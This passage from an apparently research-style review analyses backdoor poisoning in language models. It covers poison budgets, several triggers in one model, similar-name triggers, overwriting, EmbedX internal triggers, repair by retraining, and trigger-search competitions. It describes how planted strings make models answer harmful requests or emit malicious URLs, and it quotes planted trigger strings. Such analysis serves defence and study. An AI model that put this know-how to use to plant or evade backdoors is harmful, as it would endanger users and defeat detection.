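Since the test questions contain the name but not the number task, $v$ is also how strongly the trait should appear in the answers. The researchers use illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, the task gets 30 times the weight of the name, and $v$ is about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples moves almost all the weight to the name and raises $v$ to 76%. This is close to the measured 72%, but the match is not evidence for the model because the constants are illustrative.

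If the clean task only partly resembles the poisoned one, $n_c$ becomes $q\,n_c$, where $q$ is between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (identical). Unrelated data then have no effect, which is consistent with the German experiment, where general instructions failed. The formula also implies a minimum amount of poison, because $v$ cannot exceed $1/(1+c/n_p)$ however much clean data there is. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones.

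The model predicts that poison alone can never raise $v$ above $a/(a+c)$, or about 3% here, but Gemma learned the German backdoor from poisoned lists alone when there were 50,000 or more. For a fixed total number of examples and identical tasks, it predicts that the best mixture is about half poison, but German answers peaked at 30% poison. The model also leaves out the training algorithm, although Gemma never learned the German backdoor when the researchers replaced their usual optimiser, the procedure that adjusts Gemma's parameters, with a simpler one.

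An experiment with handwritten digits helps show what the clean data changed. The researchers trained a small image classifier to label the digits 0 to 4 as 7 whenever a white patch was present. The patch then worked on those digits almost every time, with or without clean data. On the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which were never poisoned, it worked 10% of the time without clean examples of 0 to 4 and 60% of the time with 9,000 of them. The contrast between patched and clean examples was necessary for the backdoor to spread much beyond the poisoned digits. The German test also used questions unlike anything in the training data, so a student that failed it may still have learned something about number lists.

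In many poisoning attacks, the attacker doesn't have to supply this contrast. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, thousands of clean refusals of similar requests provided it. Zhang and colleagues' attacker instead added a matching refusal for every poisoned conversation.

### When clean data contain the trigger

Clean examples weaken a backdoor if they contain the trigger but show normal behaviour. Wen and colleagues added correctly labelled news stories whose lengths satisfied the trigger rule. Increasing the number of these stories from 20 to 100 reduced the exact-length trigger's success rate from 97% to 78%. The minimum-length trigger's rate fell only from 98% to 95%, perhaps because its poisoned examples had many different lengths.

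A small calculation shows why common words make poor triggers even before anyone sets them off by accident. Suppose that $m$ poisoned examples all contain a word, and that a share $f$ of the $N$ clean examples contain it too. Among all the examples with the word, the share that show the target behaviour is

$$\frac{m}{m+fN}.$$

With 50 poisoned and 950 clean examples, and the word frequencies that Zhang and colleagues measured in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, about 96% of the examples containing the trigger would be poisoned if the trigger were "dormant". The share would be 50% for "explain" and 5% for "the", so a model that relied on "the" alone would be wrong 95% of the time. It could still combine a common word with another clue, such as the harmfulness of the request, so the share is a guide to how difficult a word would be to install as a trigger, not a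 strict limit.

In pretraining, $N$ is very large, so the requirement becomes much stricter. Anthropic reported that in Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If 250 poisoned documents were added to a billion clean ones, a trigger word that appears in one clean document in a million would appear in 1,000 clean documents, and only 20% of the documents containing it would show the target behaviour. For a string that nobody else uses, the figure stays at 100% however large the collection grows. This may partly explain why a fixed number of documents sufficed.

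### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, studied mathematically why a model can have room for an arbitrary rule in addition to everything else it has learned. They considered classifiers that give one of two answers, such as "spam" and "not spam".

Let $h^*$ be the correct classifier, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of ordinary inputs and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of classifiers that the learner can produce. Choose $k$ sets of inputs, $X_1, \dots, X_k$, that do not overlap. The learner can memorise them on top of $h^*$ if, for every way of assigning labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$ (each $+1$ or $-1$) to the sets, some classifier $\hat{h}$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

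$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1.$$

The memorisation capacity is the largest $k$ for which such sets exist. It measures how many extra rules the learner can adopt without making any mistakes on ordinary inputs.

To apply this to backdoors, Manoj and Blum consider only sets that an attacker can reach by adding an allowed trigger to ordinary inputs. If the capacity for those sets is zero, no backdoor of the kind they define can succeed. If it is at least one, some trigger works, provided the learner always finds a classifier that fits all its training data. If it is at least $k$, the attacker can carry out $k$ attacks at once with different triggers.

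A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and checks whether the total is positive. If inputs have $d$ dimensions but ordinary data occupy only $s$ of them, the classifier's answers on ordinary data do not depend on the weights for the other dimensions. An attacker can use those weights freely, so the capacity is at least $d-s$. With 1,000 dimensions of which the data use 200, it is at least 800. If there are enough spare dimensions, even a random change to the input makes a working trigger with high probability, and the attacker need not know what the data look like. The arbitrary choice of "SUDO" is a rough counterpart in language. By contrast, Manoj and Blum give an example in which ordinary data fill the whole space, so any linear classifier that is right about all of them leaves an attacker nothing to change and has zero capacity.

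The theory suggests that a model with a lot of spare capacity should be able to learn many arbitrary triggers, which fits the experiments. It does not give the number of triggers for language models, because they produce text and have no single correct classifier to compare with. The second condition also excludes any word that appears in ordinary inputs, since a backdoored model would sometimes be wrong about those inputs. This would exclude "dormant", which does work as a trigger.

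In Manoj and Blum's theorem, the amount of poison that guarantees success does not depend on the amount of clean data, which anticipates an experimental finding. However, this amount grows with the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, the largest number of inputs that the learner could label in every possible way. That dimension would be huge for a network with billions of parameters, so the theorem cannot explain why as few as 250 documents are enough.

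A model can have more installable triggers than its memorisation capacity. For example, a linear classifier with one spare dimension has infinitely many. An attacker could shift inputs along that dimension by 1 unit, 2 units or 3.7 units, and each shift would work as a trigger in its own training run. But a classifier that changes its answer after a shift of 1 also does so after a shift of 2 in the same direction, so the learner cannot give these triggers independent labels, as the definition of memorisation capacity requires.

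### From a few triggers to all possible strings

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $100{,}000^3 = 10^{15}$ strings of three tokens. Testing each string with its own training run would take about 32 million years at one run per second. Researchers have compared very few strings under matched conditions. Zhang and colleagues tried three words, and Rando and Tramèr tried seven strings, six of them only in reward models.

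Suppose someone drew seven strings at random from a class in which a share $p$ of strings is installable. All seven would succeed with probability $p^7$, which is below 5% if $p$ is less than about 0.65. Seven successes out of seven would therefore be good evidence that at least 65% of the class is installable. By the same standard, three successes out of three would be good evidence only that at least 37% is.

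However, these researchers did not choose their strings at random. They presumably picked ones they expected to work, and failed triggers are less likely to be published. We therefore can't use the results to estimate what percentage of all strings would work as triggers.

They do support the weaker claim that the number of installable triggers is very large. If only one three-token string in a million were installable, there would still be a billion of them. And if installable strings were that rare, it's unlikely that seven fairly arbitrary choices would all have worked. This reasoning is strongest for short strings that are rare in the clean data, with poisoning rates like those in the experiments and a simple target behaviour.

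Success in installing one kind of trigger does not carry over to another. Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoor worked far better with one kind of trigger than with another, and Krčo and colleagues' five voices gave quite different results under the same procedure. Even for short strings, claiming that 95% of a class is installable would require testing at least 59 randomly chosen strings without a single failure.

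## Several triggers in one model

Even if a very large number of triggers can be installed one at a time, a model might hold only a few at once. Sivapiromrat and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, ran the most direct test of this in language models. They tested three open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, assuming an attacker who contributes training examples but cannot alter the model directly.

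The training data covered ten classification tasks with about 500 examples each. For each of three two-word names, the researchers put the name into 150 examples from sentiment and toxicity tasks and gave those examples a wrong label. They then inserted the names into examples from tasks that the models had not trained on, and counted how often a model gave the attacker's label. They never planted a fourth name, "Tom Jerry", which served to measure how often this happens anyway. The table gives success rates in per cent, first for a model trained on that name alone and then for a model trained on all three:

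| Name | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 89.5 / 88.2 | 98.6 / 98.8 | 89.1 / 89.1 |
| Martin King | 90.1 / 90.2 | 95.9 / 96.5 | 90.9 / 92.3 |
| Paris France | 91.7 / 91.5 | 94.4 / 94.9 | 91.2 / 90.7 |
| Tom Jerry (not planted) | 19.9 / 21.0 | 20.1 / 21.7 | 18.8 / 18.4 |

The results for the planted names never changed by more than 1.5 points, and six of the nine comparisons went up. This rules out a large loss from interference, but there could still be a small one. Elsewhere the same paper reports 86.8% for a Llama model trained only on "James Bond", compared with 89.5% in the table. If these were separate training runs, chance alone can shift a result by nearly three points, and the experiment could not have detected a loss smaller than that.

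The result is not very surprising, because all three names lead to the same label. Learning one does not conflict with learning another, and the extra poisoned examples may even help. Sivapiromrat and colleagues infer that the names occupy separate regions inside the model, but success rates can't establish this. They also expect larger models to behave similarly, since earlier work found that poisoning stops getting easier beyond about 3 billion parameters. That finding does not establish how many triggers can work in one model, and three is a small number. Classification is also an easy case, since the poison only has to change the model's choice between a few labels.

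Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, set a harder test by giving every trigger its own behaviour. They tested eight triggers, each made of three rare words, in six models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger switched the output to French, German, capitals or lower case, made it positive or negative, or produced one of two fixed sentences. Two of the models already had French and German backdoors from pretraining. Each trigger the researchers added accounted for 1% of the training examples.

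The larger Llama model learned all eight backdoors. Across the six models, the researchers marked nine of the 48 backdoors as weakly learned. Eight of the nine were the capitals or lower-case backdoors, and seven were in the three smallest models. This could mean that small models lack the capacity for all eight, or that changing the case of a text is hard to learn. Testing these explanations would require models trained on one trigger each, which the study lacks.

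The eight backdoors were not independent. When Bouger and colleagues trained the larger Llama model to ignore the German trigger, the French one also largely stopped working, although further training on clean text had left it intact. Training the model to ignore one of the fixed-sentence triggers hardly affected the French one. Backdoors that work in the same model can therefore share internal mechanisms. But the eight triggers looked alike, so the model may partly have learned to ignore strings of three rare words.

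### One budget, several triggers

When the Cambridge experiment tripled the number of names, it also tripled the poison, to 9% of the data. It therefore doesn't show how well the names would work if an attacker had to divide a fixed amount of poison among them.

Let $s(n)$ be the success rate of a trigger planted alone with $n$ poisoned examples. An attacker with $B$ examples divides them equally among $k$ triggers. If the triggers neither help nor hinder one another, each should reach $s(B/k)$. A proper test needs three kinds of model:

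- one trigger alone with all $B$ examples
- one trigger alone with $B/k$ examples
- all $k$ triggers together, with $B/k$ examples each

The drop from $s(B)$ to $s(B/k)$ comes from giving each trigger fewer poisoned examples. Any difference between $s(B/k)$ and the rates in the model with all $k$ triggers comes from the triggers weakening or strengthening one another. The Cambridge experiment measured only this second difference. The budget must also be small enough for success to depend on it. If a name needs far fewer than 150 examples, the other names could cancel some of those examples' effect without visibly lowering its success rate.

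Such an experiment would also show how the number of poisoned documents needed grows with the number of triggers. Suppose one trigger takes 250 documents. If every further trigger takes another 250, ten triggers take 2,500. But some of the documents may teach the behaviour itself, which the model has to learn only once. If 200 documents do that and each trigger needs only 50 of its own, ten triggers take $200 + 10 \times 50 = 700$. This split is invented for illustration, and neither the Cambridge study nor the others described here measured the real one.

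The nearest thing to a fixed-budget test in language models is in the *BackdoorLLM* benchmark. Li and colleagues compared three triggers (a made-up word, a phrase mentioning a company and a statement of the year) with an attack that picked one of the three at random for each poisoned example. To make the models answer harmful requests, the researchers used 400 poisoned examples, so each trigger got about 133 when the three shared them. The table averages the published success rates over four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters:

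| Target behaviour | One trigger with the whole budget (average of three) | Three triggers sharing the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentiment label | 98% | 96% |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 83% | 92% |
| Answering harmful requests | 87% | 85% |
| Slanting the tone of an answer | 47% | 19% |

Sharing the poison budget among several triggers reduced success only slightly for the first three behaviours, as expected if one trigger needs less than the whole budget. Another test in the benchmark suggests this is true for harmful requests, where reducing the poison from 400 to 100 examples lowered success by only 5 to 9 points. Slanting the tone was harder even with a single trigger, and sharing the budget reduced success much more.

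Li and colleagues give only one average success rate for the three triggers together, which seriously limits the comparison. An 85% average could mean that each trigger works 85% of the time, or that two almost always work and the third works little more than half the time. The tone result is especially hard to interpret because the statement of the year succeeded only 5–13% of the time, even with the whole budget. The average for the shared attack therefore depends on how often the test used that trigger.

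Several of the same researchers had already run a fuller version on images. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li and colleagues planted ten visual triggers in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs. The triggers ranged from a single altered pixel to a slight warping of the whole picture. All ten led to the same wrong label and divided the poisoned images equally. The last column below counts the triggers that reached at least 80%, averaged over four types of classifier:

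| Total poisoning rate | Images per trigger | Average success | Triggers at 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98.5% | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 82.9% | 6 |
| 0.5% | 25 | 64.0% | 6 |
| 0.2% | 10 | 33.3% | 1 |

Ten triggers coexisted easily when there were many poisoned images. With only ten poisoned images per trigger, one trigger still worked 90% of the time, while two others worked less than 3% of the time. An attacker limited to 100 poisoned images would therefore probably do better with one or two strong triggers than with all ten. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to weak triggers rather than competition between them. This is plausible, but they do not report how well each trigger works alone with ten images, so the table does not distinguish between the two explanations.

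Here too, success depended on the target behaviour. When the triggers had to make the model assign each photograph to the class listed after the correct one, average success at a total rate of 1% was 38% instead of 83%.

### Names with similar embeddings

The Cambridge study's more worrying result concerns triggers with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their tokens. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained more models on "James Bond" together with other word pairs. In one group, pairs such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land" had embeddings very close to that of "James Bond". In the other groups, the pairs came from further down its list of nearest neighbours.

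The full name worked about equally well in all the models. Altered forms of it did not. These are the Llama success rates:

| Input | "James Bond" alone | With close pairs | With middling pairs | With distant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| "James" only | 42.7% | 70.9% | 52.1% | 43.0% |
| "Bond" only | 40.8% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 44.8% |
| One word inserted between them | 74.3% | 89.1% | 82.2% | 70.3% |
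| Two words inserted | 50.0% | 89.8% | 75.2% | 51.1% |
| Twenty words inserted | 43.7% | 86.4% | 65.3% | 45.7% |

Close pairs raised the success of "James" on its own from 43% to 71%, and the distance between the two words then had almost no effect on success. Distant pairs had very little effect. The models with distant pairs presumably had just as much poison, so the extra poison alone cannot explain the improvement from close pairs. Qwen and Gemma showed the same pattern. With twenty words inserted, close pairs raised success from 47% to 88% on Qwen and from 50% to 97% on Gemma.

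A likely reason is that the poisoned examples no longer shared an exact string. A model trained with "James Bond" as the only trigger can memorise those two words in that order, and reversing them did sharply reduce success. With several similar names as triggers, the model can learn a looser rule that covers them all, based on the kind of word that appears.

The figures suggest what this looser rule is. Suppose that "James" and "Bond" act independently, that they succeed on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of inputs when alone, and that a share $b$ of inputs gets the attacker's label anyway. An input that contains both words, far apart, should then succeed with probability

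$$1 - \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{1-b}.$$

With $b$ at 20%, this gives 82% for the model trained with close pairs, near the 86% that the researchers measured when twenty words separated the two trigger words. For the model trained on "James Bond" alone, it gives 58%, well above the measured 44%. So the first model seems to treat the two words almost as separate triggers, while the second relies on them appearing together. Although the attacker planted full names, single words from them trigger the behaviour most of the time.

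The published results for models with close pairs include no unplanted name like "Tom Jerry", so it's hard to know whether these models respond to words resembling the triggers or have begun to give the attacker's label after almost any name. The second possibility would make the backdoor much easier to notice. The inserted words also included names such as "Henry" and "Mary", which may resemble the planted first names. For example, "James Super Henry Bond" contains "Henry Bond", and some of the apparent long-range effect could come from such accidental near-triggers.

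The comparison with "James Bond" alone also varies both the number of names and the number of examples. The study did not compare 450 examples of "James Bond" with 150 examples each of three similar names, which an attacker limited to a fixed number of examples would need to choose between them. If the looser rule depends on variety, the three names should set off the backdoor on many more altered inputs.

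### Repairing the model

Sivapiromrat and colleagues then tried to repair the models poisoned with close pairs. They compared the weights of a poisoned Llama model with those of a clean one. The embeddings differed most, followed by the early MLP layers, which process each token separately. The attention layers, which pass information between tokens, differed less.

They next reset selected parts of the poisoned model to their original values and retrained only those parts on the same data without the poison. The reset was essential, and they report that retraining without it did not work well. The last column gives the average success rate of all the planted triggers:

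| Parts retrained | Share of parameters | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.3% |
| Embeddings | 12% | 86.6% |
| Later MLP layers | 49% | 49.3% |
| Earlier MLP layers | 49% | 34.5% |
| All MLP layers | 66% | 26.8% |
| Embeddings and all MLP layers | 78% | 23.0% |
| Whole model | 100% | 22.6% |

Retraining all the MLP layers brought the triggers close to the baseline of roughly 20%. The embeddings had changed most, but retraining them alone had almost no effect, so the size of a change is a poor guide to where a backdoor is. The earlier and later groups of MLP layers share 14 layers, so the difference between 34.5% and 49.3% comes from the first seven layers and the last seven, of which the first seven evidently matter more.

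This defence requires more than other removal methods do. The defender needs the original model and a copy of the training data without the poison, and anyone who has both could retrain the whole model. Retraining only the MLP layers leaves a third of the parameters unchanged.

### Triggers planted one after another

In all these experiments, the model learned its triggers in the same round of training. Planting triggers one after another weakens the earlier ones much more. When Li and colleagues added their image triggers in turn, the first, a single altered pixel, initially worked 92% of the time. Its success rate fell to 41% after they added a second trigger, a small checkerboard patch, and to 2% after a third. Almost every trigger weakened in this way, an effect they call overwriting.

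Language models also lose old triggers when trained on new ones, though less completely. In *EmbedX*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) used ordinary poisoning methods to retrain two Llama models on one new trigger word after another. The original words' success rate fell by about 10% to 40%, and it fell further as they added more words. The Cambridge result probably differs because examples of all three names kept appearing together during training, whereas retraining on a new trigger does little to reinforce the old one. Triggers that two attackers plant in the same dataset might therefore both keep working, but an attacker who poisons a later stage of training might weaken a trigger planted earlier.

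Planting a new trigger can also revive an old one. In the image experiment, the checkerboard patch's success rate had fallen to 45% but returned to 100% when Li and colleagues planted a trigger called Dynamic. The patch's backdoor also responded every time to Dynamic and to another pattern called Trojan. Li and colleagues call this cross-activation and suggest that these triggers have similar patterns of pixels. Similar names also reinforced one another in the Cambridge models. In both cases the triggers are harder to count, because two triggers that set off each other's backdoors may amount to one learned rule.

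Li and colleagues also blended four triggers into a single image pattern meant to work as a whole. The blend worked at least 90% of the time, but two of its components, shown alone, still worked on 53% and 21% of images at the end of training.

### Many words for one internal trigger

The EmbedX attack avoids this forgetting, but it assumes a much stronger attacker, who controls all of a model's training and publishes the finished model. The backdoor responds to a single internal vector, a list of numbers of the same kind as an embedding. The attacker can then link any number of words to that vector, and each word sets off the backdoor.

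Yan and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On four classification tasks, three successive trigger words each worked 100% of the time. Linking a further word took under a second, compared with about three to ten minutes for retraining with ordinary poisoned examples. In a test where the backdoor made the model output a malicious URL, they linked ten everyday words in turn, from "lorry" to "dataset". The success rate stayed at 98–99%, and about 1% of prompts without a trigger set off the backdoor, compared with 18% to 86% for one of the older methods. Words in six languages also worked at least 96% of the time.

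That model has ten triggers by the string test from earlier but only one by the mechanism test. A filter would still have to catch all ten words, but a repair that disabled the internal vector would presumably disable them all at once. Yan and colleagues also tried a defence that divides training sentences into pieces, trains several classifiers on them and takes a majority vote. It cut the attack's success rate to 62% when the model had one trigger word and had no effect when it had three.

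These results are weak evidence about ordinary poisoning, because an attacker who can only contribute data has no access to the model's internal vectors. The Cambridge models with close pairs come nearest to the same effect through training examples alone. Control over training also doesn't make every behaviour easy to install. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker the same control and tested attacks including EmbedX. The attacks could make a model's answers about a topic more negative but were less effective at making them more positive.

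Larger counts come from fingerprinting, in which developers plant secret prompts, each with its own answer, so that they can later recognise copies of their model. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) reports planting up to 24,576 of these in one model without a significant loss of performance. A model can evidently hold far more exact associations than the thousand triggers in a 2023 competition, which had ten for each of 100 target outputs. But a fingerprint is a complete prompt that only has to work by itself, whereas a trigger word like "SUDO" has to work when added to any request. The limit for fingerprints also depends on what the model has to learn. With ordinary English prompts and random answers, performance dropped significantly beyond 256 pairs.

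## Strings that set off a backdoor though nobody planted them

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers planted a thousand triggers in one model and entrants had to find them. The entrants found many strings that made the model misbehave, but not the planted ones. It is hard to tell whether these strings belong to the backdoor, because a good search can find strings that make almost any model misbehave.

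### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The organisers trained a language model on 1,000 pairs of strings, each consisting of a trigger and a target. When given the trigger, the model was meant to output the target, a harmful text such as a damaging computer command. There were 100 targets, with ten triggers each. Each trigger was a complete prompt, often an ordinary-looking sentence.

Entrants received the poisoned model, the original model, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them. For each of the other 80 targets they submitted 20 guesses. The organisers scored the guesses in two ways, which Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, set out. Both use BLEU, a measure from machine translation that runs from 0 to 1 and counts the short runs of words that two texts share. The forcing score compares what the model outputs after each guess, $G_j$,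 with the target it should produce, $T_j$, over all $N$ guesses. Recall compares the guesses themselves with the planted triggers:

$$\text{forcing} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}(G_j, T_j), \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\ \max_{x \in X} \text{BLEU}(x, y).$$

Here $Y$ is the set of planted triggers for one target, and $X$ is the set of guesses at those triggers. The organisers averaged recall over the targets. A gibberish string that produces the target perfectly scores 1 for forcing and close to 0 for recall.

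The winning team scored 0.987 for forcing and 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for recall, because the measure compares each planted trigger with its closest guess and a few words match by chance. So the winners could produce the harmful text almost at will but had learned essentially nothing about which triggers the organisers had planted. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, who won the track for the smaller of two models, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) that no entrant identified the planted triggers.

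With 20 guesses for each of 80 targets, a full entry contained 1,600 strings, twice the number of planted triggers that entrants had to find. Straznickas and colleagues' search took an average of 17 seconds on one processor to find a string that forced a target, so finding 1,600 would take less than eight hours.

A rough calculation suggests how outnumbered the planted triggers were. If a search picks at random from all the strings that force a target, and a share $q$ of them are planted, the chance that none of 1,600 picks is planted is $(1-q)^{1600}$. This falls below 5% once $q$ exceeds about 0.19%, so finding no planted trigger would suggest a share below that. With ten planted triggers per target, that means more than 5,000 working strings for each target. Real searches do not pick at random and may well be biased away from the planted triggers, so this is an illustration rather than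 an estimate.

The number of strings found also depends heavily on the search. The winners used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which repeatedly swaps tokens in a string for others that make the target more likely. Maloyan and colleagues list a forcing score of only 0.068 for a standard version of GCG. That result alone would have suggested that the model had hardly any unintended triggers.

### Why the search misses the planted triggers

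Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attributes the gap between forcing the behaviour and recovering the planted triggers to the enormous number of possible strings. That can't be the whole explanation, because the searches easily found strings that worked in the same space. The planted triggers were also poor stopping points for a search.

A string is a local optimum if changing any one of its tokens doesn't make the target more likely. A search of this kind can settle only on such strings. Straznickas and colleagues tested whether planted triggers were local optima by starting the search from them. The search stayed at about 33% of the triggers in the smaller model used for the final round, and at only 5.5% in an earlier practice model. From the rest, it moved to unplanted strings that the model responded to more strongly.

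In 50 steps, the search reduced the loss, $-\log P(\text{target} \mid \text{string})$, by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the practice model.

Training does not ensure that a planted trigger is a local optimum. It makes the target likely after that exact string but does not require the target to be less likely after similar strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a ten-token string has roughly 500,000 neighbours that differ from it by one token, and to be a local optimum the planted string would have to do at least as well as all of them. The search tries only some of the neighbours at each step, so even 33% may be too high.

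The organisers had trained the final model to resist standard searches, which probably explains why its planted triggers were harder to improve on. The model was also harder to force from random starting points. An attacker could presumably use the same technique to make a backdoor more specific, but would need to control training rather than only contribute data.

Maloyan and colleagues tried several other measures of what makes a good trigger, hoping to find one that favoured the planted strings. None did.

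### Five backdoored chat models

In the 2024 competition that Rando and colleagues organised, each of five Llama 2 chat models contained one planted string that made it answer harmful questions in general, as "SUDO" does. Entrants had to find one string per model that made its answers as harmful as possible. A reward model trained on unpoisoned data scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. Twelve teams submitted valid entries.

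| Planted string | No trigger | Random strings | Planted string's score | Best submitted string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −0.5 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| Model 2: digits and symbols | 2.5 | 2.4 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| Model 3: SpyL4bb | 1.9 | 0.6 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
| Model 4: ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | 0.8 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| Model 5: GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | 0.9 | −7.5 | −7.3 |

The random-string column shows the average score for five strings per model on a public set of 500 questions, while the other columns use a private set of 2,300. Scores for the same planted string differed by up to one point between the two sets, so small gaps between the random-string column and the others mean little.

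Rando and colleagues write that only one submitted string beat a planted trigger, but their leaderboard shows two, both on model 4. These strings scored −7.09 and −6.02, against −5.18 for the planted trigger (lower is stronger). The stronger string shared no token with the planted trigger. No submitted string beat the planted trigger on the other four models, and Rando and colleagues conclude that planted backdoors are a strong upper bound on bad behaviour. Model 4 is a counterexample, and on the other models the dozen teams may have missed stronger strings.

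Some of the best entries were planted triggers or close copies of them. One entrant recovered model 4's string exactly and model 5's without its exclamation mark. The organisers had helped by announcing that the planted strings contained no spaces and that some were readable English. The two best entries also looked for tokens whose embeddings differed most across the five models, since these tend to be the tokens in a planted string, but somebody with a single suspicious model could not make that comparison.

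The models seem to have had very different numbers of unintended triggers. On model 1, seven submitted strings scored between −4.4 and −7.0, and none looks like the planted string. On model 5, only two scored below −1.3, and both contained large pieces of the planted string. Variants of the planted string evidently worked on model 5, but unrelated strings that worked were either rare or hard to find.

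Random strings also affected some models more than others. They moved the score about 30% of the way from the untriggered level to the planted trigger's level on model 4, about 22% on model 1, and only 2% on model 2. One team submitted the same string for all five models, and it scored −3.8 on model 1 but above zero on the others. A string that worked on Llama 2 models in general should have worked on all five, so something about model 1 made it easy to set off.

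To make the backdoors strong, the organisers had poisoned 25% of the training data, five times what Rando and Tramèr had needed. The competition's results don't show whether a backdoor planted with less poison would have more or fewer unintended triggers.

### Is the string part of the backdoor?

An optimised string can force outputs from a model that nobody has poisoned. Straznickas and colleagues saw this in the second task of the 2023 competition, in which entrants attacked ordinary Llama 2 chat models without planted triggers. The same kind of search was useful in both tasks. If a search works without a backdoor, its success on a backdoored model is weak evidence about the backdoor.

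The objection weakens the 2023 results most, because those strings only had to produce a fixed piece of text. Changing a model's behaviour is harder. Straznickas and colleagues could often force the ordinary Llama 2 models to begin a compliant answer, but the models would then refuse mid-sentence. The 2024 strings had to do more, producing harmful answers to thousands of different questions.

Even so, the string that beat model 4's planted trigger is open to this suspicion. The team that found it had noticed that the model often refused in nearly the same words, so they searched for tokens that made those words less likely. This is also how one would look for a jailbreak in any chat model, with or without a backdoor.

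Telling whether a found string sets off the backdoor or is just a jailbreak requires a clean twin, a model trained in the same way on the same data without the poison. Any string that works equally well on the twin can be set aside as a jailbreak. But failure on the twin doesn't prove that a string relies on the backdoor, because the search fits the string to one model's exact parameters, and it might fail on any other model, poisoned or not.

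A researcher therefore has to run the same search on the clean twin, with the same computing budget. Suppose the search forces 98% of the targets in the poisoned model. If it also forces 95% in the clean twin, the backdoor contributes almost nothing to the result, but if it forces only 10% there, poisoning made most of the successes possible.

Poisoned training repeats the target text many times, which may make the text easier to elicit with any prompt, whether or not the model has learned a trigger. To check for this, a third model could be trained on the same target texts after prompts with no consistent trigger. If the search succeeds as often on this model as on the backdoored one, the strings work because of the model's familiarity with the text rather than a learned trigger.

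Entrants in 2023 had the original model, so they could have searched it for the same targets, but neither Maloyan and colleagues nor Straznickas and colleagues report doing so. In 2024, the five models differed mainly in their planted strings. Running every submitted string on the other four models would have been a rough control that took little effort, and the team that reused one string did a small part of this by accident. Training clean models for comparison is also practical, since Hughes and colleagues trained one for every configuration in *ToxScreen*.

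A 2023 observation suggests that some found strings made use of the poisoning. When Straznickas and colleagues searched for a trigger for one target, the search was much faster if it started from the planted trigger of an unrelated target. Sometimes it finished in one to three steps, so the new string still contained most of the old trigger. It is hard to see why such shortcuts would exist in a model that had never learned the triggers. The model may have learned one general rule, that prompts of this kind lead to harmful text, and a weaker rule about which text to produce.

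### Fragments of a trigger

Li and colleagues conclude from the altered triggers in their neuron-pruning study that a backdoor's trigger "is not unique". But those altered triggers were all pieces of the planted one, so their success doesn't show that unrelated words would work.

The results below are percentages of 50 harmful questions that the model answered:

| Model and planted trigger | Planted trigger | Average of ten fragments | Range of the fragments |
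|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, made-up word | 70 | 43 | 32–66 |
| Llama 2, phrase about a company | 66 | 55 | 36–70 |
| Llama 2, statement of the year | 66 | 53 | 30–70 |
| Qwen2.5, made-up word | 50 | 28 | 6–48 |
| Qwen2.5, phrase about a company | 38 | 35 | 22–44 |
| Qwen2.5, statement of the year | 58 | 37 | 20–60 |

Li and colleagues do not report how often the same models answered these questions without a trigger, or how often unpoisoned models answered them. This matters most for Llama 2, because a backdoored version of the same model answered 35% of harmful requests without any trigger in the *BackdoorLLM* benchmark. That study used different questions and a different test of success, but if Li and colleagues' Llama 2 model had a similar rate, the weakest fragments had no effect.

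Results from the Qwen model with the made-up word partly substitute for the missing control. The word's last three letters produced harmful answers to only 6% of the questions, so the rate without a trigger was probably not much higher. Longer fragments reached 36% to 48%, too large a difference to be chance with 50 questions. For this model at least, fragments seem to set off the backdoor, and longer ones generally do so more often.

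The researchers also searched for triggers by machine, across five models and four kinds of attack, and did find strings unrelated to the planted ones. Most were three-token gibberish. On 712 new questions, the strings from the search worked about as well as the planted triggers, and the two averages were within three percentage points of each other for every model.

The found strings closely match the planted trigger's success rate partly because the researchers kept only strings that reached 90% of that rate during the search. They don't say how many they rejected, and they again give no figure for models without a trigger. One Gemma model answered 21% of the questions with its planted trigger and 20–21% with each of three found strings. If it would have answered a fifth of them anyway, any harmless string would have passed the test.

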